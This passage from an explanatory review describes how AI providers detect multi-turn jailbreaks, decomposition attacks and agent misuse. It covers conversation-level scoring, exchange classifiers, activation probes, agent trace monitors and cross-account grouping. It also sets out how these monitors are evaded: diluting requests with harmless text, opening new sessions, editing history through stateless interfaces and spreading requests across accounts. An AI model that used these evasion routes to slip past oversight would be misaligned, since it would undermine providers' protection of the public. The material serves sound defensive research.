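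Averaging these scores would miss persistent attacks. If every message scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however long the user keeps trying, and never reaches Corll's blocking threshold of 0.7. Corll's formula starts from the highest score and adds to it:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \max_i s_i + 0.45\,\frac{m}{n} + 0.15\,(c-1) + \beta_e + \beta_r\right).$$

Here $m$ of the $n$ messages match at least one category, and $c$ is the number of different categories matched. If there are no matches, the term with $c$ is zero. The bonus $\beta_e$ is 0.2 if the scores rise steadily over three or more messages. If the user keeps sending nearly the same message, the bonus $\beta_r$ is 0.7, which is enough by itself to block the conversation. Each bonus is zero if its condition isn't met.

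The table applies the formula to an invented conversation.

| User's message | Message score | Conversation score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how to reset a router | 0 | 0 |
| Says an administrator has approved the next request | 0.3 | 0.525 |
| Asks what a firewall does | 0 | 0.45 |
| Tells the model that it is now in an unrestricted mode | 0.5 | 0.875 |

After the fourth message, the highest score is 0.5, half the messages match, and they match two categories. The total is 0.5 + 0.225 + 0.15 = 0.875, so the proxy blocks the request.

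The harmless third message lowered the score because the formula uses the share of matching messages, not their number. If the user had started with 15 more harmless messages, the final score would have been 0.697, just under the threshold. For the same reason, twenty suspicious messages in a row score no higher than one suspicious message on its own, unless one of the bonuses applies.

In Corll's main test, the formula caught 90.8 percent of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of 10,066 harmless conversations. But nearly all the attacks consisted of phrases taken from existing jailbreak prompts, which suits a method that searches for phrases. The formula caught none of the attacks in two other collections, one of which included Crescendo-style attacks. Corll considers these outside the method's scope because the users' wording was innocuous. The formula would also miss the burglar, since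 each of his questions scores zero and so does the total.

### Whole conversations against single messages

Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of reading a conversation in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*. They gave several classifiers 2,400 conversations, roughly half of them attacks. In one condition, the classifier received all the messages joined together. In the other, it scored each message separately, and one flagged message was enough to flag the conversation. BAGEL, their own system, averages the scores of up to nine small classifiers; the table shows the version with all nine. ShieldGemma is a classifier from Google.

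| Classifier | Recall, whole conversation | False positives, whole conversation | Recall, single messages | False positives, single messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 84.5% | 50.8% | 82.0% | 59.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 11.4% | 6.2% | 29.1% | 23.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 16.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 19.6% |

Reading the whole conversation reduced false positives for all three classifiers, as expected when each makes one decision instead of several. For OpenAI's API, however, recall and the false positive rate both fell by 17.7 percentage points, so it flagged fewer conversations without getting any better at telling attacks from harmless ones.

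BAGEL improved on both measures, but it still flagged half of the harmless conversations. Its underlying classifiers accept only 512 tokens, so the researchers truncated longer conversations. They had trained BAGEL only on single prompts and didn't train the other two on multi-turn conversations. The results suggest that a classifier may need training on conversations before the history helps it much.

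### Anthropic's exchange classifier

Anthropic's 2025 system checked the user's input and the model's output with separate filters. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this by having the model replace the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words, such as food flavourings. The answer alone may look like a recipe to an output filter, but a classifier that also receives the question can identify what the words stand for.

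They therefore built an *exchange classifier*. It checks the user's message, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it. Every check uses the conversation so far as context.

To test it, they paid people to look for a single jailbreak strategy that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table compares the old design with three versions of the new one. The last column shows how much computation each design uses relative to the old one.

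| System | Vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refused on real traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the separate filters, but only 15 vulnerabilities were found across both systems. If the two designs were equally vulnerable and each query had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 about one time in four. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affected the comparison much. The exchange classifier also took longer to break. Four strategies got answers to all eight questions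 despite the separate filters, after 27 hours of work on average. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

Checking every answer with the exchange classifier cost 50% more than the old design. The two-stage cascade saves money by having a smaller classifier check every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Attackers in the paid programme found no strategy that got almost fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, but they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

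The production system makes the first stage cheaper still by using a probe that reads activations the answering model has already computed. At each token $t$ it calculates

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot \psi_t + b),$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the activations from every layer, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

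Training such a probe is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe to give that sentence a score of 0.5. The researchers gave more weight to the tokens the probe already scored as most harmful, so that it could give a harmless opening a low score without a penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, which stops a single odd word from triggering a flag.

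When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a larger classifier checks the exchange. This happened for about 5.5 percent of traffic. The final score is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's score and 0.45 on the classifier's. The combination works better than either alone, probably because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic tested this system alongside the live service on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. It flagged 0.05 percent of queries, while the 2025 system had refused 0.38 percent. Context probably accounts for little of that improvement, because the researchers' newer version of the separate filters refused only 0.073 percent.

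These tests covered jailbreaks that end in a forbidden answer, so collecting acceptable fragments and combining them elsewhere would not have counted as a vulnerability under the researchers' definition. The probe could also be weak against context drift. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a probe on single exchanges, and conversation history made that probe rate harmful answers as more benign. If the same happened here, the larger classifier might never examine the answer, because it receives only what the probe passes on. The single vulnerability found in 198,000 queries suggests that this weakness is not easy to exploit.

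### Test sets made mostly of drift

Hu and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.94 on 14,038 conversations. F1 combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged conversations that are really attacks:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest alternative the researchers tested, scored 0.87. Interpreting these scores requires knowing what the 5,856 attacks were, so the table groups them according to the researchers' descriptions.

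| Kind of attack | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | 2,330 | 40% |
| Personas, appeals to trust, claimed authority | 1,805 | 31% |
| One harmful message in a harmless conversation | 729 | 12% |
| Harmless conversation with a harmful final request | 469 | 8% |
| Instructions to ignore the rules | 318 | 5% |
| Coded language | 111 | 2% |
| Harmful request split into fragments | 94 | 2% |

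The detector missed about 465 attacks. It could have missed all 94 of the fragmented ones and still achieved its recall of 92 percent.

The training labels are an even bigger obstacle to detecting aggregation. Hu and colleagues labelled a conversation as a jailbreak if at least one of the model's answers contained harmful content, and as safe otherwise. A detector that followed this rule perfectly would miss pure information aggregation, where each answer is acceptable but the answers together are harmful. The training data did include 2,095 conversations in which the user split up a task, so the detector may have learned to recognise some such conversations.

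The comparison with Opus also favours the new detector, because the detector had trained on 98,626 conversations that included the same kinds of synthetic attack as the test. More than half of the attacks in the test were synthetic. The researchers removed test conversations that shared an opening or ending with the training data, but this wouldn't remove similarities in style.

The F1 of 0.94 also depends on 42 percent of the test conversations being attacks. If 100 conversations in a million were harmful, a classifier with the same error rates would correctly flag 92 and falsely flag about 28,000, for an F1 below 0.01. The false-positive rate might be lower on ordinary traffic, since some of the harmless test conversations were designed to resemble attacks.

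*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* tests more directly whether success on drift carries over to aggregation. Its detector is a small network that tracks changes of subject, disclosures and weakening refusals. The researchers left one type of attack out of the training data and then tested the detector on that type, first with two other types in training and then with four. The table shows the AUC for the basic version of the detector.

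| Type left out of training | AUC, two other types | AUC, four other types |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing down refusals | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Splitting a forbidden request | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Collecting details about a person | 0.08 | 0.42 |

The detector recognised the wearing down of refusals without having trained on it, probably because one of its inputs measures that. It did worse than guessing on the two types closest to information aggregation. The figures for personal details were very low partly because the researchers' harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie, whose names the software that tracks disclosures recognised more readily than the invented names in the attacks. When training included every type, the AUC was at least 0.86 for each, so the detector can learn these patterns but doesn't infer them from drift.

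Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, given the full transcripts of the same synthetic conversations, had AUCs of at least 0.98 on every type. These scores may not show that they can detect aggregation, because the template for split requests ends with the user asking the model to put the pieces together. A classifier could detect that last request without detecting that the earlier answers were hazardous in combination. A decomposition attacker would normally combine the answers elsewhere, without making that request.

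Scores on synthetic conversations can also be poor predictors of performance on human-written ones. The researchers tested both classifiers on 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats. Llama Guard's AUC fell from 0.996 on synthetic conversations to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard's was 0.997. All 750 attacks were gradual escalations, so Qwen3Guard's result is good evidence that it can detect escalation but doesn't show whether it can detect aggregation. It may also have been able to separate many of the conversations by subject, because the ordinary chats didn't cover the attacks' harmful topics.

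The study's own detector ranked the human-written conversations well, with an AUC of 0.919, but at the threshold chosen on synthetic conversations it caught only 21 percent of the human-written attacks. An operator who relied on the AUC would have expected far better protection. The paper's other fixed-threshold figures may be unreliable, because it lists Qwen3Guard as flagging every harmless conversation at a setting that catches 90 percent of attacks, which is impossible with an AUC of 0.997.

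### Length as a giveaway

A classifier can score well on a test by detecting something irrelevant, which in multi-turn data is most likely to be conversation length. The human-written attacks come from CoSafe, where all 750 gradual escalations have three user messages and all 1,050 other conversations have one. Counting user messages therefore separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1. Many of the one-message conversations were also not harmless, since they contained direct attacks.

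The researchers first combined their three signals with a simple weighted sum, which had an AUC of 0.9999 on CoSafe, almost entirely because the harmless conversations were shorter than the attacks. When they replaced the short conversations with 132 ordinary chats that had three user messages, as the attacks did, the AUC fell to 0.083. The ordinary users had changed the subject more than the attackers had, so the measure of drift gave them higher scores.

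One remedy is to make the conversations in both groups equally long, as the researchers did in their synthetic test, where every conversation has eight user messages. Hu and colleagues instead added 278 harmless conversations of at least 20 messages to their test set. This check is useful, but the added conversations make up only 3 percent of the harmless ones, so even frequent errors on them would hardly change the overall false-positive rate. In real use, a classifier that had learned to associate length with harm would mostly flag people working on a novel or a large piece of software.

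### Long transcripts can weaken the classifier

A classifier may become less reliable when it reads a long conversation. *LongGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers on inputs of about 250 to 32,000 tokens and found that their recall on unsafe content fell by 50 percentage points on average. Their accuracy on safe content fell by only 1.3 points, so the usual error was to label unsafe content as safe.

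The researchers then tested whether length itself was responsible. When they added harmless text around the harmful passage, recall fell from 76 to 25 percent. When they repeated the harmful passage instead, recall fell by only about 18 points over the same range. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution. An attacker can produce the same effect by asking about harmless topics, such as recipes and holiday plans, between the harmful questions.

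Dilution should be less of a problem in conversations like Salmani and Lewis's, where most of the late answers were unsafe. Their results may still understate the decline. If Llama Guard 4, which labelled the answers, received the whole conversation and weakens in the same way, it would have marked some unsafe answers near the end as safe.

Limiting what the classifier reads reduces dilution but omits text that may matter. Hu and colleagues' detector keeps only the last 24 messages, and at most the first 256 tokens of each. In a conversation of 100 messages, it would miss any fragments the user collected in the first 76. A request at the end of a long pasted document could also fall outside the token limit. Cunningham and colleagues cut conversations to 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with other classifiers, so that comparison doesn't show how the probes perform on longer ones.

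### Requests in separate conversations

Starting a new conversation defeats all of these designs, because the classifier cannot read the earlier one. If the burglar asks about the school holidays on Monday and the trains on Thursday, in separate conversations, the classifier receives one ordinary question each time. Liao and colleagues' decomposition attacks worked this way, and the group that misused Claude Code also divided its work among separate instances.

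A user who reaches the model through a stateless developer interface may not even need to start a new conversation, because their own software supplies the history and can leave parts of it out. They could delete the earlier questions, keep the facts learned from them, and send only what the next question needs. A classifier that relies on this history cannot recover the missing messages. Deleting the history also undoes context drift, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who relies on information aggregation, because that attacker still has the answers.

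## Monitors that follow actions and users over time

Besides the text of a single conversation, a provider can monitor the actions an agent takes with its tools or everything a user has asked across conversations. In both cases the provider has to decide when it has enough evidence, because the early stages of a harmful project can look like ordinary work.

### Watching what an agent does

In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a benchmark that tests whether and when a monitor detects misuse. Part of it covers malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, and the rest covers decomposition.

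For decomposition, they started with 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones that other researchers had divided into short requests. The harmful tasks have three to thirteen requests each, with a median of seven. Gemma 4 26B played the agent. It answered the requests in order, chose from 25 tools such as web search, email and file access, and made up the tools' outputs. The resulting records, called traces, average about 30 messages. A second version of each harmful task has harmless requests mixed in, which raises the average to 42 messages.

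To judge timing, Pramod and colleagues define a *harm window* that opens with the message in which the agent first commits to a concretely harmful action and closes with the tool call that achieves the user's goal. In one trace, the agent drafts a deceptive email to a company's staff at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68 and excludes the draft, because an unsent email harms no one. Most windows are much shorter, with a median of 10 messages.

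Claude Opus 5 marked where each window opens. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful traces, so the timing results exclude those traces. A model from another company marked exactly the same opening message in 27 of 40 traces, so the boundaries are approximate.

Each monitor gives scores from 1 to 10 as the trace unfolds and raises its first flag when a score reaches the threshold. Four of them show the main differences:

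- The *single-message monitor* reads only the agent's latest message and judges the action in it.
- The *aim monitor* reads everything so far and judges what the tasks could achieve together.
- The *action monitor* also reads everything so far, but judges only the agent's latest action.
- The *quote monitor* picks out suspicious passages from the history, then scores those passages without the rest.

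The table gives their results with Gemma 4 as the monitoring model. The last two columns use thresholds that flag at most 10 percent of harmless traces.

| Monitor | AUC | Harmful traces flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Aim | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quote | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

All four monitors separate harmful traces from harmless ones well, but even the best raises its first flag at the right time in only half of the harmful traces. With Qwen3.6 27B as the monitoring model, the best result is slightly higher, at 54 percent, and 56 percent on the traces without added harmless requests.

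The last column is also somewhat optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues picked the threshold that gave each monitor its best timing on the test traces. When they instead set the thresholds beforehand on separate harmless traces, the action monitor's share fell from 43 to 21 percent and the aim monitor's from 17 to 4 percent.

### Flags that come too early

Nearly all the mistimed flags came before the window opened. At most 3 percent of harmful traces got their first flag after it closed, when the harm had already occurred.

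The aim monitor's low share of well-timed flags is partly due to how the benchmark counts them. The monitor scores the user's messages as well as the agent's, and it often flagged the request immediately before the agent's first harmful message. The benchmark counts those flags as too early, although their timing is almost ideal for an operator. When Pramod and colleagues counted only flags on the agent's messages, the monitor's share of well-timed flags rose from 17 to 41 percent.

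They also examined 21 flags that came more than one message early. Eighteen were for preparatory steps that the window excludes by definition, such as drafting a deceptive email or searching for a target's login details. Two were for steps that were already harmful, so the window should have opened sooner, and only one was a plain mistake.

How much an early flag matters depends on what the operator does with it. If operators end the task, they stop an agent that has not yet harmed anyone and might never have. If they only monitor the agent more closely, a flag during preparation is more useful than one after the first phishing email has gone out.

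### Why one message is often enough

The single-message monitor's AUC of 0.90 is far above Llama Guard 3's 0.60 on decomposed knowledge questions. The main reason is probably that an agent carries out the harm itself. To steal the data, the agent has to log in with someone else's password, and the monitor reads the message where it does this. When a user only collects facts, as the burglar does, the harmful step happens outside the conversation.

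Other results from the benchmark support this explanation. Even a 2-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.86 when it judged one message at a time, so the evidence can't be very subtle. In another test, Pramod and colleagues hid the user's stated intent and the agent's explanations of its actions from the aim monitor. It then caught 84 percent of 50 harmful traces, up from 70 percent, so the tool calls still gave it plenty of evidence. They had set the threshold on traces with nothing hidden, though, so some of the increase may only mean that the monitor gave all traces higher scores.

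But the two AUCs are not directly comparable. The harmless traces are ordinary tasks, whereas the harmless questions in the Llama Guard test were about the same dangerous subjects as the harmful ones. A trace also contains many messages, and one high score is enough to flag it. In addition, many of these tasks include a step that a careful reader would reject in isolation. In DecompBench, where the steps are mostly routine office operations, safety classifiers flagged almost none of the instructions. A single-message monitor might do better on DecompBench than those classifiers because its input would include the agent's actions, but it would probably do worse than it did here.

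Reading the full history still raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.09 in each of the nine models that Pramod and colleagues tested with and without it. However, the monitor has to reread the trace at every step. For 30 messages of equal length, rereading everything after each new message means reading 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages, compared with 30 if the monitor reads each one once.

### When the agent refuses

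Sometimes an agent recognises the danger and stops. To test how monitors handle this, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful traces up to the agent's first harmful commitment and replaced that commitment with a refusal. They count any flag on these traces as a false positive, because the agent never takes the harmful action.

On most models, the monitors that judge the agent's action flagged 28 to 48 percent of these traces, almost always for the preparation before the refusal rather than the refusal itself. The aim monitor flagged 82 to 99 percent of the traces on the nine models where it had a usable threshold. It usually scored the refusal between 8 and 9.3, apparently because the agent confirms the suspicion of fraud when it says it is declining a request that looks like fraud.

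It is debatable whether these flags are errors. They don't help an operator who only wants to prevent harmful actions, since the agent has already refused. But the user did ask for something harmful and may try again in a new conversation, so the refusal is useful evidence for an operator trying to identify such users.

### Keeping a user's most suspicious requests

A simple way to monitor a user is to give a classifier that person's most recent requests from all conversations. Brown and colleagues found that this worked when a large share of the requests were harmful, but failed when harmless requests pushed the harmful ones out of the classifier's input. They therefore built a buffer that keeps the most suspicious requests instead of the most recent.

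Their trained version of Llama Guard scores every request separately, and the buffer stores up to 30 with the highest scores, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a second model reads the stored requests together and labels the user harmful or harmless. The system refuses later requests from users labeled harmful.

Suppose ten of a user's 400 requests belong to a harmful project. On average, the latest 30 requests would contain fewer than one of the ten. The buffer would contain about three if the scores follow two bell curves, as in the earlier estimate for single-message filters, and have the trained filter's AUC of 0.76. A model that reads three related requests together may notice a pattern that no single request reveals.

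Brown and colleagues simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier requests. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard as the second model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the buffer seems to need a model that can reason about several requests at once. Some improvement is expected because a harmful user provides more evidence than a single request.

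Even the better system would flag many harmless users. At settings that caught 90 percent of harmful users, only 13 to 19 percent of the buffer's flags were correct. That share depends on the proportion of simulated users who were harmful, and it would be much lower on a real service, where such users are rare.

The buffer also relies on single-request scores, which decomposition is meant to keep low. If the burglar also asks about poison for a crime novel he is reading, that question may displace the one about the last train. As harmless requests accumulate, more of them will score highly by chance and take up space in the buffer. Brown and colleagues found that this dilution could still raise false positives considerably for every classifier they tried.

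### Recording what a user has obtained

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose recording what the model has produced for a user instead of how suspicious the requests were. They first tested whether separate sessions help an attacker. They split two harmful projects, one involving phishing and the other a weapon, into steps and gave the same steps to nine models in three ways. A run counted as a success if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist.

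Runs succeeded 18.7 percent of the time when all the steps were in one message, 26 percent when the steps came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4 percent when each step had its own session. In this test, seeing the earlier steps apparently made the models more cautious, which is the opposite of context drift. But separate sessions made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

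For the monitor, experts list the components of each type of attack. After a session $s$, the system records which components the model produced as a row of ones and zeros, $x_s$, and adds them to the user's inventory, $u$:

$$u_s = u_{s-1} \lor x_s.$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so an entry becomes 1 when the model first produces that component, and stays 1. The system flags the user when the inventory contains a fixed share of the components for any attack.

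If an attack has five components and the threshold is three, a user could obtain one in January, another in March and a third in June, with hundreds of harmless sessions in between. The June session would still trigger the flag, because harmless sessions add nothing to the count and don't lower it. A system that keeps a short summary of past sessions has to leave things out before it is clear which pieces will matter.

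Because the inventory can only grow, it can cause false alarms. Over two years, a web developer might build a login page, write code that sends newsletters and draft a password-reset email, and so collect much of what a phishing attack needs. Deleting old entries would reduce these false alarms but help a patient attacker. The method is also limited to attacks that the experts have listed, and they are unlikely to have listed a burglar's interest in trains and school holidays.

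### Misuse spread over several accounts

The buffer and the inventory both depend on linking requests to one person, and using several accounts breaks that link. Brown and colleagues point out that running many accounts takes money and effort, and that switching between them may itself look unusual. They suggest that providers could make disposable accounts harder to create by requiring stronger proof of identity or payment.

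Monitors can also compare accounts with one another. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each conversation a suspicion score and groups it with similar conversations from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together to determine whether they belong to one campaign. Most requests never reach this step, so the system adds almost no delay for about 99 percent of traffic.

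They hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations, mostly from coding agents. The table compares their system with an ordinary monitor that reads one conversation at a time.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Grouped across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
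| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Grouped across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

A campaign counts as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests, so some attackers had made progress before the first block. Catching 85 percent of campaigns in the larger test required the monitor to flag 4.3 percent of harmless conversations. The researchers report that the system's advantage narrows as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large, and a real service would probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

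Grouping works only if the pieces of an attack resemble one another. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that without a reliable way to link accounts, no monitor can both stop a persistent attacker and spare harmless users who make the same requests.

### Notes that inform later answers

A record of past conversations can also help the model answer more carefully without accusing the user of anything. In May 2026, OpenAI announced *safety summaries* for ChatGPT, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, not for general personalisation.

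For example, a man might write on Monday that he wants to hurt his brother-in-law, then open a new conversation on Thursday and ask what time a particular bar closes. The second conversation looks harmless on its own, but if ChatGPT had a note about the first, it could try to calm him down or decline to help.

OpenAI tested the summaries together with training that teaches the model to use context more carefully. Across separate conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52 percent in cases of possible harm to others and by 39 percent in cases of suicide or self-harm. Within long single conversations, they improved by 16 percent in cases of harm to others and by 50 percent in cases of suicide or self-harm. The gains within single conversations presumably came more from the training than from the summaries, since the model can already read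 the earlier messages.

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, which makes the improvements hard to interpret. If the percentages are relative, an improvement of 50 percent could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90. The tests also used conversations designed to be difficult, so the results are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT answers safely in ordinary use.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT wary of someone for no good reason, though an overly cautious answer does less damage than a wrongful suspension. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries.

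The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where information aggregation is a greater concern. Useful summaries would be harder to write in those areas. A threat against a brother-in-law is obviously worth recording, but the importance of a routine technical question may become clear only several conversations later.

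### Suspending accounts

Companies also take action against accounts. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes how the company monitors use of its products and combines automated detection with human review. It doesn't report how many accounts OpenAI reviews or suspends, or how often the company makes mistakes.

Anthropic banned the accounts it identified in the Claude Code espionage campaign. Brown and colleagues cite this as evidence that providers can act against decomposed misuse at the account level. But the attackers had already broken into several organisations, so the bans limited the harm without preventing it. Brown and colleagues also note that Anthropic did not specify how the attackers had divided their activity among accounts. The case therefore can't show how well account monitoring would work against an attacker who carefully keeps accounts separate.

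### How many false alarms a provider can afford

The 10 percent limit in the Oxford benchmark is 200 times the rate at which Anthropic's production classifier flags real traffic. The table applies such rates to a million harmless cases, assuming a person spends five minutes on each flag.

| Share flagged | Example | Flags per million | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Limit in the Oxford benchmark | 100,000 | 8,333 hours |
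| 1.5% | Monitor that groups accounts, in the larger test | 15,000 | 1,250 hours |
| 0.05% | Anthropic's production classifier | 500 | 42 hours |

The comparison is rough because a "case" is a whole agent task in the first row, a conversation in the second and a single query in the third. Anthropic's figure also includes any flags that were correct, so its false-positive rate may be lower.

If 100 tasks in a million were harmful, a reviewer using the aim monitor at the 10 percent limit would have to check roughly a thousand flags to find one harmful task. Someone who gave an agent five harmless tasks a week could expect a flag about twice a month.

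Operators can't always solve this by raising the threshold. Pramod and colleagues chose 10 percent because it was the loosest common limit at which most of their monitors had a usable threshold. With Gemma 4, five of six combinations of monitor and threat had no usable threshold at 2 percent, including at least two of the three for decomposition. When a monitor gives its maximum score to more than 2 percent of harmless traces, even the highest threshold flags too many of them.

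The aim and action monitors may do better with another model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, they caught 55 percent of the harmful decompositions at the maximum score and flagged no harmless traces. But the test included fewer than 150 harmless traces, and a monitor with a 1 percent false positive rate would often flag none in a sample that small.

### Privacy and the people most likely to be flagged

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a mechanism for surveilling users, and warn that their high AUCs are not evidence that these monitors are ready to block real traffic. Monitors that follow users over time raise further concerns because they have to store information about everyone, including the great majority who never misuse the service.

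These monitors may store especially sensitive data, because the requests that look most suspicious can also be the most private, such as a question about an overdose or a violent relative. A buffer would keep those requests and discard the rest. For example, a nurse might ask hundreds of questions about shift patterns and patient care, along with 30 about lethal doses. The second model would read only those 30, without the questions that make it obvious she is a nurse.

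A per-turn filter that blocks a student's question about a virus still lets the student ask about something else, but Brown and colleagues' system refuses all later requests from a user it has flagged. Biologists and security researchers whose work protects others could lose access this way. A provider could reduce the harm by having a person review each case before suspending anyone, but then a stranger would read the user's private conversations.

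Comparing accounts can cast suspicion on a user because of what other people ask. Thirty students with the same cybersecurity assignment would send similar, suspicious-looking requests from thirty accounts, as a coordinated attack might. The simulated attacks in Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' experiment were practice exercises of the kind used to teach and test security skills. The researchers treated these exercises as forbidden for the experiment, but say they are not arguing that real services should refuse them.

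Providers can limit how long they keep records and who sees them. OpenAI's safety summaries expire, whereas Isak and Dressman's inventory is permanent. When a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI doesn't give the parent access to conversations by default. In rare cases, it may notify the parent when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. It then shares only what parents or emergency services need to protect the teenager.

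These limits also make monitoring less effective, since a note that expires after a month can't help detect a project that takes a year. Stronger identity checks would make it easier to link accounts, but would exclude people without the right documents and deter some who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a woman asking how to leave a violent husband.
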